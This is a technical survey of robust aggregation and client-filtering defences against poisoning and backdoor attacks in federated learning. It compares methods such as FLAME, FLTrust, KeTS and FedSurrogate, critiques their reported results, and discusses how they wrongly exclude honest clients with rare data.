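The table shows how each rule behaves in three situations that a server can't rule out in advance. In the last column, attackers are a minority of all clients but happen to make up more than half of those selected for one round.

| Rule | No attackers | Several groups of attackers | Attackers are over half of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, reject the smaller group | Rejects up to half of the clients unless a minimum separation prevents it | May leave some attackers with the honest clients | Rejects the honest clients if the groups separate |
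| Krum | Keeps one client | Tolerates them if $f$ covers all groups together | May choose an attacker |
| Multi-Krum, keeping $n - f$ | Rejects $f$ honest clients | Tolerates them if $f$ covers all groups together | Keeps some attackers |
| FLAME | Keeps a majority but may reject many others | Rejects groups that stand apart | Keeps attackers that form one group |
| Largest cluster | Keeps everyone if it makes no split | Keeps the honest clients if they form the largest group | Keeps attackers that form one group |
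| CosDefense | Rejects at least one client, often about half | Rejects groups with high scores | Can still work if attackers score high |
| FoolsGold and CONTRA | May reduce the weight of honest clients with similar data | Can catch any group whose members are alike | Can still work if attackers are alike |

Rejecting honest clients does not always slow training much. When Nguyen and colleagues ran FLAME without attackers, the model needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds, and at most four, to reach 99% of its normal accuracy. They measured this on household device traffic, where losing some clients may matter little because several clients hold data from the same type of device.

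Bad rounds are common when the server selects few clients at a time. In Yaldiz and colleagues' set-up, with 30% of clients malicious and ten selected per round, attackers outnumber honest clients in 3.9% of rounds, or about 31 of the 800 rounds after the attack begins. If the server runs Krum with $f = 3$, six attackers that send identical updates all get a score of zero, so Krum chooses one of them. A single bad round can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed for plain averaging.

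Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of clients per round and found that FLAME removed the backdoor every time. But only 25 of the 100 clients were malicious and each round included at least 60, so attackers never made up more than 42% of a round. In separate tests, FLAME failed once attackers exceeded half of the clients. At exactly half, it accepted every client, probably because neither side was large enough to form its own group.

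Similarity rules work better in rounds where attackers outnumber honest clients. In Awan and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, half of the 100 clients were malicious and ten took part in each round. With random selection, attackers would outnumber honest clients in 37% of rounds, yet FoolsGold kept the success rate of label flipping between 1.4% and 4.2%. But accuracy with FoolsGold was only 67% to 76%, compared with 90% for a model trained without an attack or a defence.

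Liu, Shan and colleagues have the server keep a list of several models instead of picking one group. They guarantee that at least one model performs well, without a strict limit on the share of honest clients. Someone still has to choose a model from the list, but can test the models on real examples instead of comparing updates.

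## Does it help to compare clients with their past or with trusted data?

A server that only compares clients with each other cannot distinguish two colluding attackers from two similar hospitals. It can get other evidence from each client's earlier updates, from a small set of trusted examples, or from having other clients test the results. Trusted examples help most. In one test, a server with 100 of them trained an accurate model even though 60% of the clients were malicious, which a majority rule cannot do reliably. However, if the evidence is wrong or unrepresentative, the server may penalise honest clients.

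### Predicting a client's next update

FLDetector relies on the fact that an honest client's data stay the same between rounds, so its update should change only because the shared model has changed. The server predicts client $i$'s update in round $t$ as

$$\hat{g}_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat{H}^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $g_i^{\,t-1}$ is the client's previous update, and $w_t$ and $w_{t-1}$ are the current and previous shared models. An update here is a gradient, which gives the slope of the client's error for each parameter. The Hessian $\hat{H}^t$ describes how much each slope changes when each parameter changes, so multiplying it by the model's movement gives the expected change in the slopes.

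Suppose a client's slope for one parameter was 0.50, the shared parameter then fell by 0.1, and the Hessian is 2. The server predicts that the client's next slope will be $0.50 + 2 \times (-0.1) = 0.30$. A reported slope of 0.31 would be consistent with the client's past, but −0.40 would not.

The Hessian of a network with 1.66 million parameters has about 2.8 trillion entries, so the server never computes it in full. Instead, it uses an approximation called L-BFGS to estimate the product directly from recent changes in the shared model and the aggregated update.

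Each round, the server measures the distance between every client's predicted and actual update and divides it by the sum of all clients' distances. A client's suspicion score is the average of its normalized distances over a window of recent rounds. If the gap statistic indicates more than one group of scores, the server uses k-means to split the clients in two. It then removes the group with the higher average score, whatever its size, and restarts training.

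The rule itself therefore doesn't need an honest majority. But attackers can distort the aggregated updates that the server uses to estimate the Hessian, and the design relies on a robust aggregation rule to handle missed attackers. Such rules usually do need an honest majority.

*FLDetector* reports tests on three image datasets against one untargeted attack and three backdoor attacks. The filter detected untargeted attackers better than the methods it was compared with, and backdoor attackers better or about as well. After the server removed the flagged clients, robust aggregation produced models as accurate as those trained without attackers. But *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later tested FLDetector and found that it often failed, which the paper attributed to non-IID data.

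One possible reason is that the formula uses the same Hessian estimate for every client, although clients with different data have different Hessians. If the true Hessian value for the client above is 4, the client will send 0.10 even if it is honest, which differs from the prediction by 0.20.

The formula also suggests that ordinary data poisoning is hard to detect this way, because a client that trains normally on the same false labels every round is as consistent as an honest one. FLDetector targets model poisoning instead.

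### Keeping a reputation

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) gives each client a reputation between 0 and 1 that combines three scores. The consistency score compares the direction of the client's update with a running average of its earlier ones. The anomaly score falls if the update is unusually far from the average of all updates in that round. The behaviour score is higher for clients that take part regularly and respond at a steady speed.

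The server compares each client's reputation with a threshold $\Theta$, excluding clients below $\Theta/2$ and giving reduced weight to those between $\Theta/2$ and $\Theta$. The threshold rises as the model converges and falls when many updates look suspicious, so that the server does not exclude too many clients during an attack. Attackers could exploit this, because if 30% of updates are blatantly false, $\Theta$ drops by 0.15 and subtler attackers can pass more easily.

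After each round, a client's reputation rises by 0.05 or falls by 0.15, so one bad round cancels three good ones. In Younesi and colleagues' published algorithm, these changes also apply to clients that did not take part, so a new client, which starts at 0.5, could reach 1 in ten rounds without sending anything. An honest client below the cut-off would keep losing reputation, and the server might never select it again.

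In their tests, the server selected ten of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds. When malicious clients sent random noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.2% with 5% of clients malicious and 85.1% with 30% malicious. Without the reduced weights for suspicious clients, accuracy with 30% malicious was 76.7%.

FLARE did much worse against the "a little is enough" attack, whose updates stay close to the honest average. Younesi and colleagues measure detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that are flagged. FLARE scored 0.86 on MNIST but 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

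The higher F1 scores reported for FLARE are difficult to interpret because they include scores of 0.86 to 0.96 with no attack, when there are no malicious clients to find. The score may instead measure how well FLARE recognises honest clients. If so, a filter that excluded nobody would score 0.89 with 20% of clients malicious, about the same as FLARE's result against most attacks on SVHN.

Younesi and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that clients cannot forge identities. If clients could forge identities, an attacker could escape a bad reputation by opening a new account.

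### Clients that rarely return

FLDetector needs a client's update from the previous round, and FLARE needs several earlier updates before its consistency score is informative. Like AUROR, both need clients that return often. If a server selects 1,000 of a million phones at random in each of 1,000 rounds, the average phone takes part once, and only about one of the 1,000 phones in a round also took part in the round before.

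For most phones, the server would have no earlier update from which to predict the current one. For the rest, a prediction based on an update sent hundreds of rounds earlier would be much less reliable, because the Hessian changes as the model's parameters change.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

Trusted data avoid this problem because the server can judge a client the first time it appears. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) have the server collect a small, clean "root dataset" and train on it in each round, as a client would. Their example is Google, whose employees type on Gboard to create such data.

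If $g_0$ is the server's own update, client $i$'s trust score is its cosine similarity to $g_0$, with negative values replaced by zero:

$$t_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i \rVert\,\lVert g_0 \rVert}\right).$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes a weighted average:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\,g_i.$$

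FLTrust is mainly a weighting method. It gives a client zero weight, and so excludes it, only when the angle between the client's update and the server's is 90 degrees or more. Four clients with cosine similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4 would get 50%, 42%, 8% and 0% of the total weight.

In the main tests, all clients took part in every round, 20% of them were malicious, and the server had 100 trusted examples. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the final model misclassified when there were 100 clients with moderately non-IID data.

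| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 54 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Label flipping | 21 | 56 | 27 | 45 | 18 |
| Designed against trimmed mean and median | 81 | 51 | 72 | 75 | 20 |
| Designed against FLTrust | 90 | 58 | 69 | 82 | 20 |

A backdoor attack with scaled-up updates succeeded every time under plain averaging and 2% of the time under FLTrust. On MNIST with IID data, when 60% of the clients carried out the attack designed against FLTrust, its error was still 4%, the same as plain averaging without any attack. FLTrust therefore does not need an honest majority.

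Cao and colleagues also tested what each part of the method contributes. On non-IID MNIST, a model trained only on the 100 trusted examples had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust, so the clients' data were still useful. If the server kept negative similarities instead of replacing them with zero, the error was 28% without an attack and at least 90% with one.

They prove a limit on how far any number of malicious clients can move the final model from the best one, but the proof assumes that the error is a strongly convex function of the parameters (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which is not true of neural networks. The limit also grows with the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of trusted examples. With over a million parameters and 100 examples, the limit would be too loose to be useful.

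The proof also assumes that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the clients' data. Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust works well as long as the two distributions do not differ too much. But suppose the server has no eights and equal numbers of every other digit, while one honest client has all the eights and nothing else. At the start of training, the server's slopes for the final-layer biases are 0.1 for the 8 and about −0.011 for every other digit. The client's are −0.9 for the 8 and 0.1 for the others. The two sets of slopes point in exactly opposite directions, so on the biases alone FLTrust would give that client a weight of zero.

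### Testing each client's model

The server can also run each client's model on trusted examples and measure its loss, the error that training tries to reduce. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) use k-means to split the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group, then average only the low-loss models. Their method needs just one honest client besides the server, and every client takes part in every round.

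The experiments used ten clients with IID data, five of which turned malicious at round 15 of 50. When those five flipped the labels of handwritten digits, accuracy averaged 98.4% with loss-based clustering, 49.8% with Multi-Krum and 36.7% with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, loss-based clustering did no better than Multi-Krum, with both at about 65% under all three attacks tested. Unlike Multi-Krum, loss-based clustering did not require the number of attackers as an input.

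The server in these tests had far more trusted data than the server in FLTrust. Kritharakis and colleagues split each dataset's 10,000 test images into one part for measuring accuracy and another for screening clients. The sizes they give imply about 5,000 screening images for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for MNIST, roughly as many as each client had for training.

The argument for robustness starts with a simpler rule that keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the server's data. If that loss is always within $\delta$ of the true loss, the chosen model's true loss is at most $2\delta$ above the honest clients' average, even if an attacker sent it. If the server's data is representative, $\delta$ shrinks as the server collects more examples. Otherwise $\delta$ can stay large however many examples there are, and honest clients whose kinds of data the server lacks may be put in the high-loss group.

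Low loss on clean examples also does little to rule out a backdoor, and Kritharakis and colleagues did not test backdoor attacks. They did not test colluding attackers either. One attacker could submit a decoy update with a very high loss so that k-means groups the other attackers with honest clients.

### Making a reference without clean data

Dou and colleagues object that a server cannot know the distribution of data that never leave the clients' devices. Their method, SafeFL, creates artificial examples from the history of the shared model:

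1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models with k-means, averages the largest cluster and saves each resulting shared model.
2. It starts with 100 artificial examples and repeatedly adjusts their inputs and labels, so that training a saved model on them for 15 steps produces something close to the model saved 15 rounds later.
3. In every later round, it measures the loss of each client's model on these examples.

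One version of the filter keeps the clients whose loss on artificial data is no higher than the median, and the other clusters the losses and keeps the largest group. Dou and colleagues argue that the artificial data need not resemble the clients' data as long as malicious and honest models perform differently on it.

Both versions need an honest majority, especially in the early rounds. If attackers form the largest cluster in those rounds, the server will build its examples from corrupted models. Honest clients outside the largest cluster don't influence the examples, so their models may later have a high loss.

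Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five image datasets with 30% of the clients malicious. The clustering version classified 94% to 100% of clients correctly against an untargeted attack, two backdoor attacks and a mixture of attacks. With no attackers, it wrongly excluded at most 2% of clients.

The results for the median version do not fit its description. It should reject about half of the clients in every round, yet Dou and colleagues report that it classified 92% to 99% of them correctly when all were honest. The error rates in their table are also a problem, because with 30% malicious clients they match the overall accuracies only if the false positive and false negative columns are swapped.

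GShield, by Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, replaces trusted examples with trusted rounds. The server assumes that every client is honest for the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, it calculates the cosine similarities between clients' final-layer gradients and uses k-means to find the main group. It averages that group's mean similarity and standard deviation over the trusted rounds to get $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Afterwards, it rejects any client whose similarity score $s_i$ gives too high a value of

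$$d_i = \frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma}.$$

GShield depends on the trusted phase being free of attackers. In their tests, Sameera K. M. and colleagues ensured this by adding malicious clients only after that phase ended. The operator of a real server would have to control who joins at first, or hope that attackers arrive later. If attackers were present from the start, honest clients would have to form the main group, or GShield would treat the attackers' similarities as normal.

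GShield assumes that every client is honest during the trusted phase, but it still leaves out the smaller k-means group, so the reference can be unrepresentative even without attackers. The reference may also go out of date. Younesi and colleagues found that honest updates varied 2.3 times as much in early rounds as after the model converged, so limits based on early rounds may be too loose later.

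The tests used 50 clients with non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.5$), half of which took part in each round. After five trusted rounds, a quarter of the clients began relabelling one class as another. On clothing images, the final model recognised 92% of the attacked class with GShield, 89% with the trimmed mean and 85% with FLAME. On network traffic records, it recognised 77% with GShield and less than 1% with any of the four other defences.

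More trusted rounds did not always help. With 15 trusted rounds instead of five, the 77% result fell to 62%, and the result on handwritten digits fell from 98% to 88%. Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested only label flipping, so their results do not show whether GShield works against falsified updates.

### Asking other clients

Clients have plenty of real data, so the server could ask them to test the updates. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*. Sending every update to every client would take too much bandwidth, so the server randomly divides the updates into groups and averages each group into a "sub-model". It sends each sub-model to a few clients, usually three, none of whom contributed to it. These clients report which classes the sub-model gets wrong.

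If one tester reports a problem, the server halves the sub-model's weight. If more than half do, it discards the sub-model.

The grouping also makes scaled-up attacks easier to detect. Suppose the server averages 50 updates, and one attacker multiplies its update by 50 so that a backdoor survives the averaging. In a sub-model of five updates, the attacker's update is ten times too strong and ruins the accuracy testers measure. If the attacker multiplies by five instead, the sub-model works normally, but the backdoor is too weak once the server averages all ten sub-models.

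Colluding attackers could evade this. Ten attackers, each in a different sub-model, could scale their updates by five and together have the full effect. Zhao and colleagues found that a sub-model could be accurate on both the normal task and the backdoor only when the scaling factor matched the sub-model's size, so these attackers would aim for that match.

In the main test of the weights, one of ten sub-models was poisoned. Halving its weight reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 15%, and two reports reduced the rate to 10%. Reducing the weight only to 0.75 did not stop the attack.

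The server cannot tell which update in a sub-model caused the problem, so it penalises the honest ones too. Zhao and colleagues consider a round with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten updates per sub-model. About two thirds of the sub-models would then contain at least one malicious update. If testers flagged all of these sub-models, the server would discard most of that round's honest updates.

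The scheme sets no strict limit on the number of attackers, but it needs most testers to be honest. *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning* also notes that client-side testing depends on truthful reports. Zhao and colleagues calculate a probability of only 0.0003 that a sub-model contains exactly one attacker and gets three malicious testers. But attackers can also falsely accuse sub-models that contain no attackers. In the same round, such a sub-model would have at least one malicious tester about 30% of the time, and one false report is enough to halve its weight.

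Non-IID data make it harder to find suitable testers. A client that only has images of cats and dogs cannot judge how well a model recognises trucks. In the scheme by Zhao and colleagues, clients therefore tell the server which classes they have enough examples of, and the server sends them sub-models to test on those classes.

The server makes only as many sub-models as there are clients able to test the rarest class, so that no client is overloaded. If only two of 50 selected clients have enough truck examples, it makes two sub-models of 25 updates each. Every accusation then affects up to 24 honest clients, and an attacker can use a larger scaling factor without standing out. Attackers could also falsely claim to have many truck examples, which would let them judge the class that the fewest honest clients can check.

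## Which honest clients do filters reject, and can that be reduced?

Filters are most likely to reject honest clients whose data differ from everyone else's, such as a clinic that treats a rare disease. They can exclude such clients even when nobody is attacking, and doing so may hardly change overall accuracy. Newer methods reject fewer honest clients by looking for groups among the outliers, testing each class separately or checking suspected clients again. However, each method also gives attackers something to imitate.

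### Ten honest clients and no attack

Suppose ten honest clients train a model to sort medical scans into ten classes, one of which is a rare disease. Seven are general hospitals, each with 5,000 scans split equally among the other nine classes. The other three are specialist clinics with 350 scans each, of which 70% show the rare disease and the rest are split equally among the other classes. About 2% of all the scans show the rare disease.

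At the start of training, the slope for a class's final-layer bias is 0.1 minus the share of the client's scans in that class. For the rare disease, the slope is 0.1 for the hospitals and −0.6 for the clinics. We assume that all clients take the same number of training steps and that one epoch moves each bias by a tenth of its starting slope, in the opposite direction.

| Change in one epoch | Seven hospitals | Three clinics | Gap |
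|---|---|---|---|
| Bias for the rare disease | −0.010 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Bias for each other class | 0.001 | −0.007 | 0.008 |

With $\alpha = 0.02$, the value Shen and colleagues used for handwritten digits, only the bias for the rare disease is an indicative feature. Weights leading to that class can split the clients in the same way. The three clinics are in the smaller group each time, so AUROR removes them all, because it excludes any client that is in the smaller group on more than half of the indicative features. A malicious client with an equal mix of classes would also have a slope of −0.6 if it relabelled two thirds of its scans as the rare disease.

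The server then retrains the model on the hospitals' scans, none of which show the rare disease. Suppose the model trained on everyone's data recognised 80% of rare-disease scans and 90% of the others. On 10,000 test scans, 200 of them with the rare disease, it would get $160 + 8{,}820 = 8{,}980$ right. The new model misses all 200 but still gets 8,820 of the others right. Accuracy on the rare disease falls from 80% to zero, but overall accuracy falls only from 89.8% to 88.2%.

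Other filters have the same problem. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that clients with only a few classes send updates that legitimately point in different directions, so Krum may switch between honest groups from round to round. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) argues that Krum and Multi-Krum tend to reject unfamiliar information whether it comes from attackers or honest clients. Its experiments used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as the unfamiliar data. Adding noise to the model, as FLAME does, reduced accuracy on these planes more than on ordinary test images, so accuracy on rare data can fall even if the server keeps every client.

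### Minority groups mistaken for attackers

*Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning on non-i.i.d. data* (Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer, 2023) counted how often filters rejected clients that represent minority groups. In one test, 50 clients trained a model on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Thirty clients held no records of Black people, and 19 held only records of Black people. The remaining client was malicious and relabelled low-income Black people as high-income. The other tests used data on Olympic athletes, with South Asians as the minority, and on bank customers, with divorced people as the minority.

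The baseline filter measured each update's distance from the average update and found the range containing the middle half of those distances. It rejected any update whose distance fell outside that range by more than 1.5 times the range's width (the interquartile range). The table compares this filter with three alternatives that Singh and colleagues proposed. The percentages are calculated from their counts of rejected minority updates over 100 rounds.

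| Method | Census | Athletes | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 9.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| Groups based on declared attributes | 5.4% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian mixture | 6.9% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| DBSCAN | 6.6% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

These figures do not show how much of the problem comes from being in a minority, because Singh and colleagues give no matching counts for the majority. They do report that the gap between the two groups' rejection rates was only two to three percentage points in two of the three baseline runs on census data. The gap in the third was 24 points, but that figure may have a misplaced decimal point.

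The simulated minority clients were also unusually alike. The 19 clients in the census test held 1,500 records each, or 28,500 in total, but the dataset contains only 4,228 Black people. Each person's record must therefore appear about seven times on average, which makes these clients easier to recognise as a group than real ones would be.

### Outliers that resemble each other

The three alternatives assume that honest minority clients resemble each other and that an attacker resembles no other client. With DBSCAN, a density clustering method, the server rejects only the updates that belong to no group. The Gaussian mixture method models the updates as three overlapping bell-shaped groups and rejects any update that is very unlikely under all three combined.

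In the first alternative, minority clients publish attributes such as sex, age or ethnicity. The server groups similar clients and compares each update only with others in its group. This method had the lowest rejection rates, but publishing people's ethnicity conflicts with the system's aim of keeping data private. Attackers could also declare false attributes.

The group sizes in the tests are unclear, because Singh and colleagues define $k$ as the minimum group size but treat $k = 1$ as having no separate groups. Their best results came from $k = 3$. If this means groups of three, the interquartile rule could not reject any client in them. For example, if three updates have distances of 1, 1 and 100, the middle half runs from 1 to 50.5, so the upper limit is $50.5 + 1.5 \times 49.5 = 124.75$ and the update at 100 is accepted.

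DBSCAN would keep the three clinics in the example if it required only three similar updates to form a group. It would still reject a single clinic whose patients have a disease that no other clinic treats. Three colluding attackers could also send nearly identical updates and be accepted as an honest minority. FoolsGold would treat this similarity as evidence of an attack.

Singh and colleagues tested only one attacker at a time and left collusion for future work. They also did not report how often each method caught the attacker, so some of the improvement could come from rejecting fewer clients, both honest and malicious.

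### Comparing a client only with itself

An honest client that resembles nobody else needs a test that does not depend on other clients. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, compare each client's update $u_t$ with its own previous update $u_{t-1}$. Every client starts with a trust score of 1 and loses $0.1\,d$ each time it takes part, where

$$d = 1 - \cos(u_t, u_{t-1}) + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert.$$

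If the update turns by more than 90 degrees, the score drops to zero and the client can never take part again. The server then uses kernel density estimation to draw a smooth curve of the score distribution. It finds the last dip in the curve before 1 and keeps only clients with scores above that point.

Gangwal and colleagues tested KeTS with 100 clients on non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.5$). Without an attack, KeTS reached 83.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 83.8% for plain averaging. Both methods reached 61.3% on clothing images. With 20 malicious clients, KeTS's accuracy stayed above 82% on digits and 60% on clothing in all six untargeted attacks. FLTrust needed more than 2,000 trusted examples to match KeTS on the digits, over three times as many as each client had.

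These results suggest that KeTS kept most of the useful data, but Gangwal and colleagues do not report how many honest clients it excluded. KeTS could exclude more of them in longer training because trust scores never rise. Suppose an honest client's consecutive updates have a cosine of 0.9 and are 0.1 apart. Then $d = 0.2$, so the client's trust score falls by 0.02 each round and reaches zero after 50 rounds, which is how long the KeTS tests ran.

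Updates also tend to shrink as a model approaches its best accuracy, so chance has more effect on their direction. A single reversal permanently excludes a client. In one test, attackers who switched to sending honest updates triggered this rule. An honest hospital whose patients change suddenly might trigger it too.

Like FLDetector, KeTS can miss attackers that train on the same false labels every round. Gangwal and colleagues suggest adding the median or the trimmed mean to deal with this, but both rules can suppress honest outliers.

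### Testing each class separately

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, use trusted examples to measure what each client contributes to each class. A client can then perform poorly overall and still keep its influence if it helps with a class that the others handle badly. Its score is

$$S_d = \sum_k \left[\max\left(1, \left(\frac{\bar{L}_k}{\bar{L}}\right)^{s_2}\right) \frac{s_1(\bar{L}_k - L_{k,d})}{M_k} + C s_1\right],$$

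where $L_{k,d}$ is the loss of client $d$'s model on class $k$, $\bar{L}_k$ is the average client's loss on that class, $\bar{L}$ is the average over all classes and $M_k$ measures how much losses vary. The server weights updates by these scores.

Valadi and colleagues set $s_1$ and $C$ to 3. They start $s_2$ at 3 and adjust it each round to minimise the loss on the trusted examples. With ten classes and these starting values, an average client scores 90. Suppose a clinic's loss is one $M_k$ better than average on a rare disease but one $M_k$ worse on each of the other nine classes. If the average loss on the rare disease is twice the overall average, the clinic's advantage there counts $2^3 = 8$ times. Its score is $90 + 24 - 27 = 87$, compared with 66 if every class counted equally. (The full method also adds a term for overall loss.)

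In one CIFAR-10 test, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. Accuracy on those classes stayed near zero under most methods, including plain averaging. The model learned both classes under FedVal, and partly learned them under a filter that removed the 40% of clients with the highest loss. Rare classes can therefore be lost even without a filter, and judging clients on a balanced set of examples can help.

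Another test used handwriting from 3,597 people, with far more examples of each digit than of each letter. FedVal raised accuracy on lowercase letters from 32% under plain averaging to 53%. Most of the other robust methods also treated digits and letters more equally than plain averaging did, so robust methods do not always disadvantage rare classes. In a test on US income data, FedVal raised recall (the share of positive cases the model finds) from 19% to 50% for underrepresented groups. For this test, Valadi and colleagues added each group's recall to the score, so the server had to be told which groups mattered and have examples from them.

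Attackers could exploit the bonus for difficult classes. A malicious client that performed like the clinic on the rare disease and like an average client on the other classes would score 114 and get 27% more weight than average. It could use that weight to plant a backdoor, which tests on clean trusted examples rarely reveal.

Valadi and colleagues also recognise that a decoy could raise the average loss and so make other attackers look better. They consider this mostly irrelevant for classification, where they regard the loss as limited, and suggest that the server could cap the loss as a possible fix for other kinds of prediction. However, the usual cross-entropy loss for classification also has no upper limit unless the server sets one.

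### Rare data or false labels?

A model makes large errors on a client's data both when the data are unfamiliar and when the labels are wrong. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, separate these cases by adding a measure that does not use labels. Their dispersion score measures how clearly the model's internal outputs separate a client's images into groups:

$$D = \log \frac{\sum_j n_j \lVert \bar{\mu} - \mu_j \rVert^2}{C - 1},$$

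where $n_j$ is the number of images in group $j$, $\mu_j$ is the group's centre, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of all the outputs and $C$ is the number of classes.

A high loss probably means that the labels are wrong if the model separates the images well, or that the data are unfamiliar if it separates them badly. The server clusters clients into three groups by their loss and their dispersion, which measures how well the model separates their images. It drops the group whose loss is unexpectedly high for its dispersion, or asks those clients to train only on images that the shared model classifies confidently. It also gives more weight to clients with low dispersion so that the model learns more from difficult data.

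Wu and colleagues tested FedPCA on CIFAR-10, brain scans and images of skin disease. To represent rare data, they added visual noise to the images of 10% or 20% of clients. In the tests below, another group of clients had entirely false labels. This group was 20% of clients for CIFAR-10 and 10% for the medical images. The worst-group figure is the model's accuracy on normal or noisy images, whichever is lower.

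| Data | Worst group, plain average | Worst group, FedPCA | Average, plain average | Average, FedPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.0% | 79.8% | 74.9% | 85.0% |
| Brain scans | 74.4% | 80.2% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Skin disease | 37.8% | 54.4% | 52.8% | 59.1% |

Removing mislabelled clients worked better when FedPCA also gave extra weight to difficult data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst group was 67.8% with removal alone, 71.0% with the extra weight alone, and 79.8% with both.

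These tests used noisy photographs as a simple substitute for rare data, so they do not show how well FedPCA handles data from a rare disease or an underrepresented population. The dispersion score also depends on the number of images. A client with a tenth as many images but the same separation between groups scores 2.3 lower, so the server may treat a small dataset as a difficult one.

Clients calculate and report their own loss and dispersion scores, so an attacker could easily deceive FedPCA by reporting a high loss and low dispersion to look like an honest client with rare data. In the CIFAR-10 tests, a client's weight was proportional to $e^{-3D}$, where $D$ is the dispersion score, so reporting a score one point lower would multiply the attacker's weight by about 20. Wu and colleagues tested attackers that used false labels but did not test any that misreported their scores.

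### A second check for suspects

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, accept that the first round of filtering will flag honest clients, so they add a way to rescue them. In each round, the server follows these steps:

1. It finds the five layers of the model on which clients' updates differ most in direction.
2. It clusters clients on these layers and trusts the main group, which must contain more than half of the clients. The rest are suspects.
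3. It compares how each client's model differs from the average with the direction of the average update, using a fixed set of layers, and averages the resulting score over past rounds.
4. It moves outliers among the trusted clients to the suspects, then rescues suspects whose scores are no higher than 0.4 and no higher than the suspects' median.
5. For each remaining suspect, it replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client.

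Trusted clients get a weight of 1, rescued clients 0.7, and clients with replaced layers 0.3. The next table shows results on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients and 4 attackers planting a backdoor. Plain averaging reached 90.3% accuracy, but the backdoor worked almost every time.

| Method | Attackers detected | Honest clients rejected | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 62.0% | 42.1% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
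| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 87.9% | 1.6% |

FLAME accepts a group of at least 11 of 20 clients, so if it rejects all four attackers, it can reject at most five of the 16 honest clients, or 31%. Its actual rejection rate for honest clients was close to this maximum.

Rejecting honest clients seems to reduce accuracy more when their data differ from one another. On CIFAR-10, FLAME's accuracy, averaged over three attacks, was 3.6 percentage points lower than that of plain averaging with IID data and 6.8 points lower with non-IID data. The noise that FLAME adds may explain part of both gaps.

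Abacha and colleagues write that FedSurrogate had the lowest false positive rate in every test, but in their own results FoolsGold had a lower rate against one attack on CIFAR-100. FoolsGold rejected 1.0% of honest clients and caught 99.8% of attackers, while FedSurrogate rejected 7.9% and caught 98.8%. In all their tests, malicious clients trained for five epochs per round and honest clients for two, which may have made the attackers easier to detect.

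Abacha and colleagues state that honest clients should have high scores, but their rescue rule selects clients with low scores. The rule can normally rescue only about half of the suspects, because its cut-off is never above the median. With five honest suspects and four attackers, it could rescue every honest client. With ten honest suspects and no attackers, five would still have their layers replaced. They report false positive rates only for tests with attackers.

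A wrongly flagged client still has some influence through its other layers. But the five layers it loses are the ones on which clients disagree most, so they may contain what the model could have learned from that client's unusual data. Replacing them with another client's layers keeps the number of contributors the same but doesn't preserve that information.

Attackers could also exploit the unreplaced layers, which still enter the shared model with a weight of 0.3. Abacha and colleagues tested attacks that hid a backdoor in a few layers or made malicious updates resemble honest ones. None succeeded in more than 2.6% of cases, although one raised the false positive rate to 16.4%. In a separate test, the backdoor's success rate rose to 15% when 40% of clients were malicious and to 75% when 45% were.

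### What exclusion costs a client

An excluded client loses its influence on the model but may still have to use it. The patients of the three clinics in the example would get a model that cannot recognise the disease they are most likely to have. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) lists further harms from mistaking an honest client for an attacker, including damage to its reputation, exclusion from later projects and lost payments.

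Some systems give smaller rewards or worse models to clients that seem to contribute little. Taik and colleagues argue that this can punish institutions for having scarce or unusual data. In medicine and finance, the harm may fall on patients or customers, who had no part in deciding how the system measures contributions.

These harms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 clients are malicious, and a filter matches FedSurrogate's rates in the table, detecting 99.8% of attackers and rejecting 9.1% of honest clients. In a typical round, it would flag all ten attackers and about 90 honest clients, so nine out of ten flagged clients would be honest. A system that used these results to withhold payment or ban clients would need an appeals process, but KeTS does not readmit clients once their trust score reaches zero.

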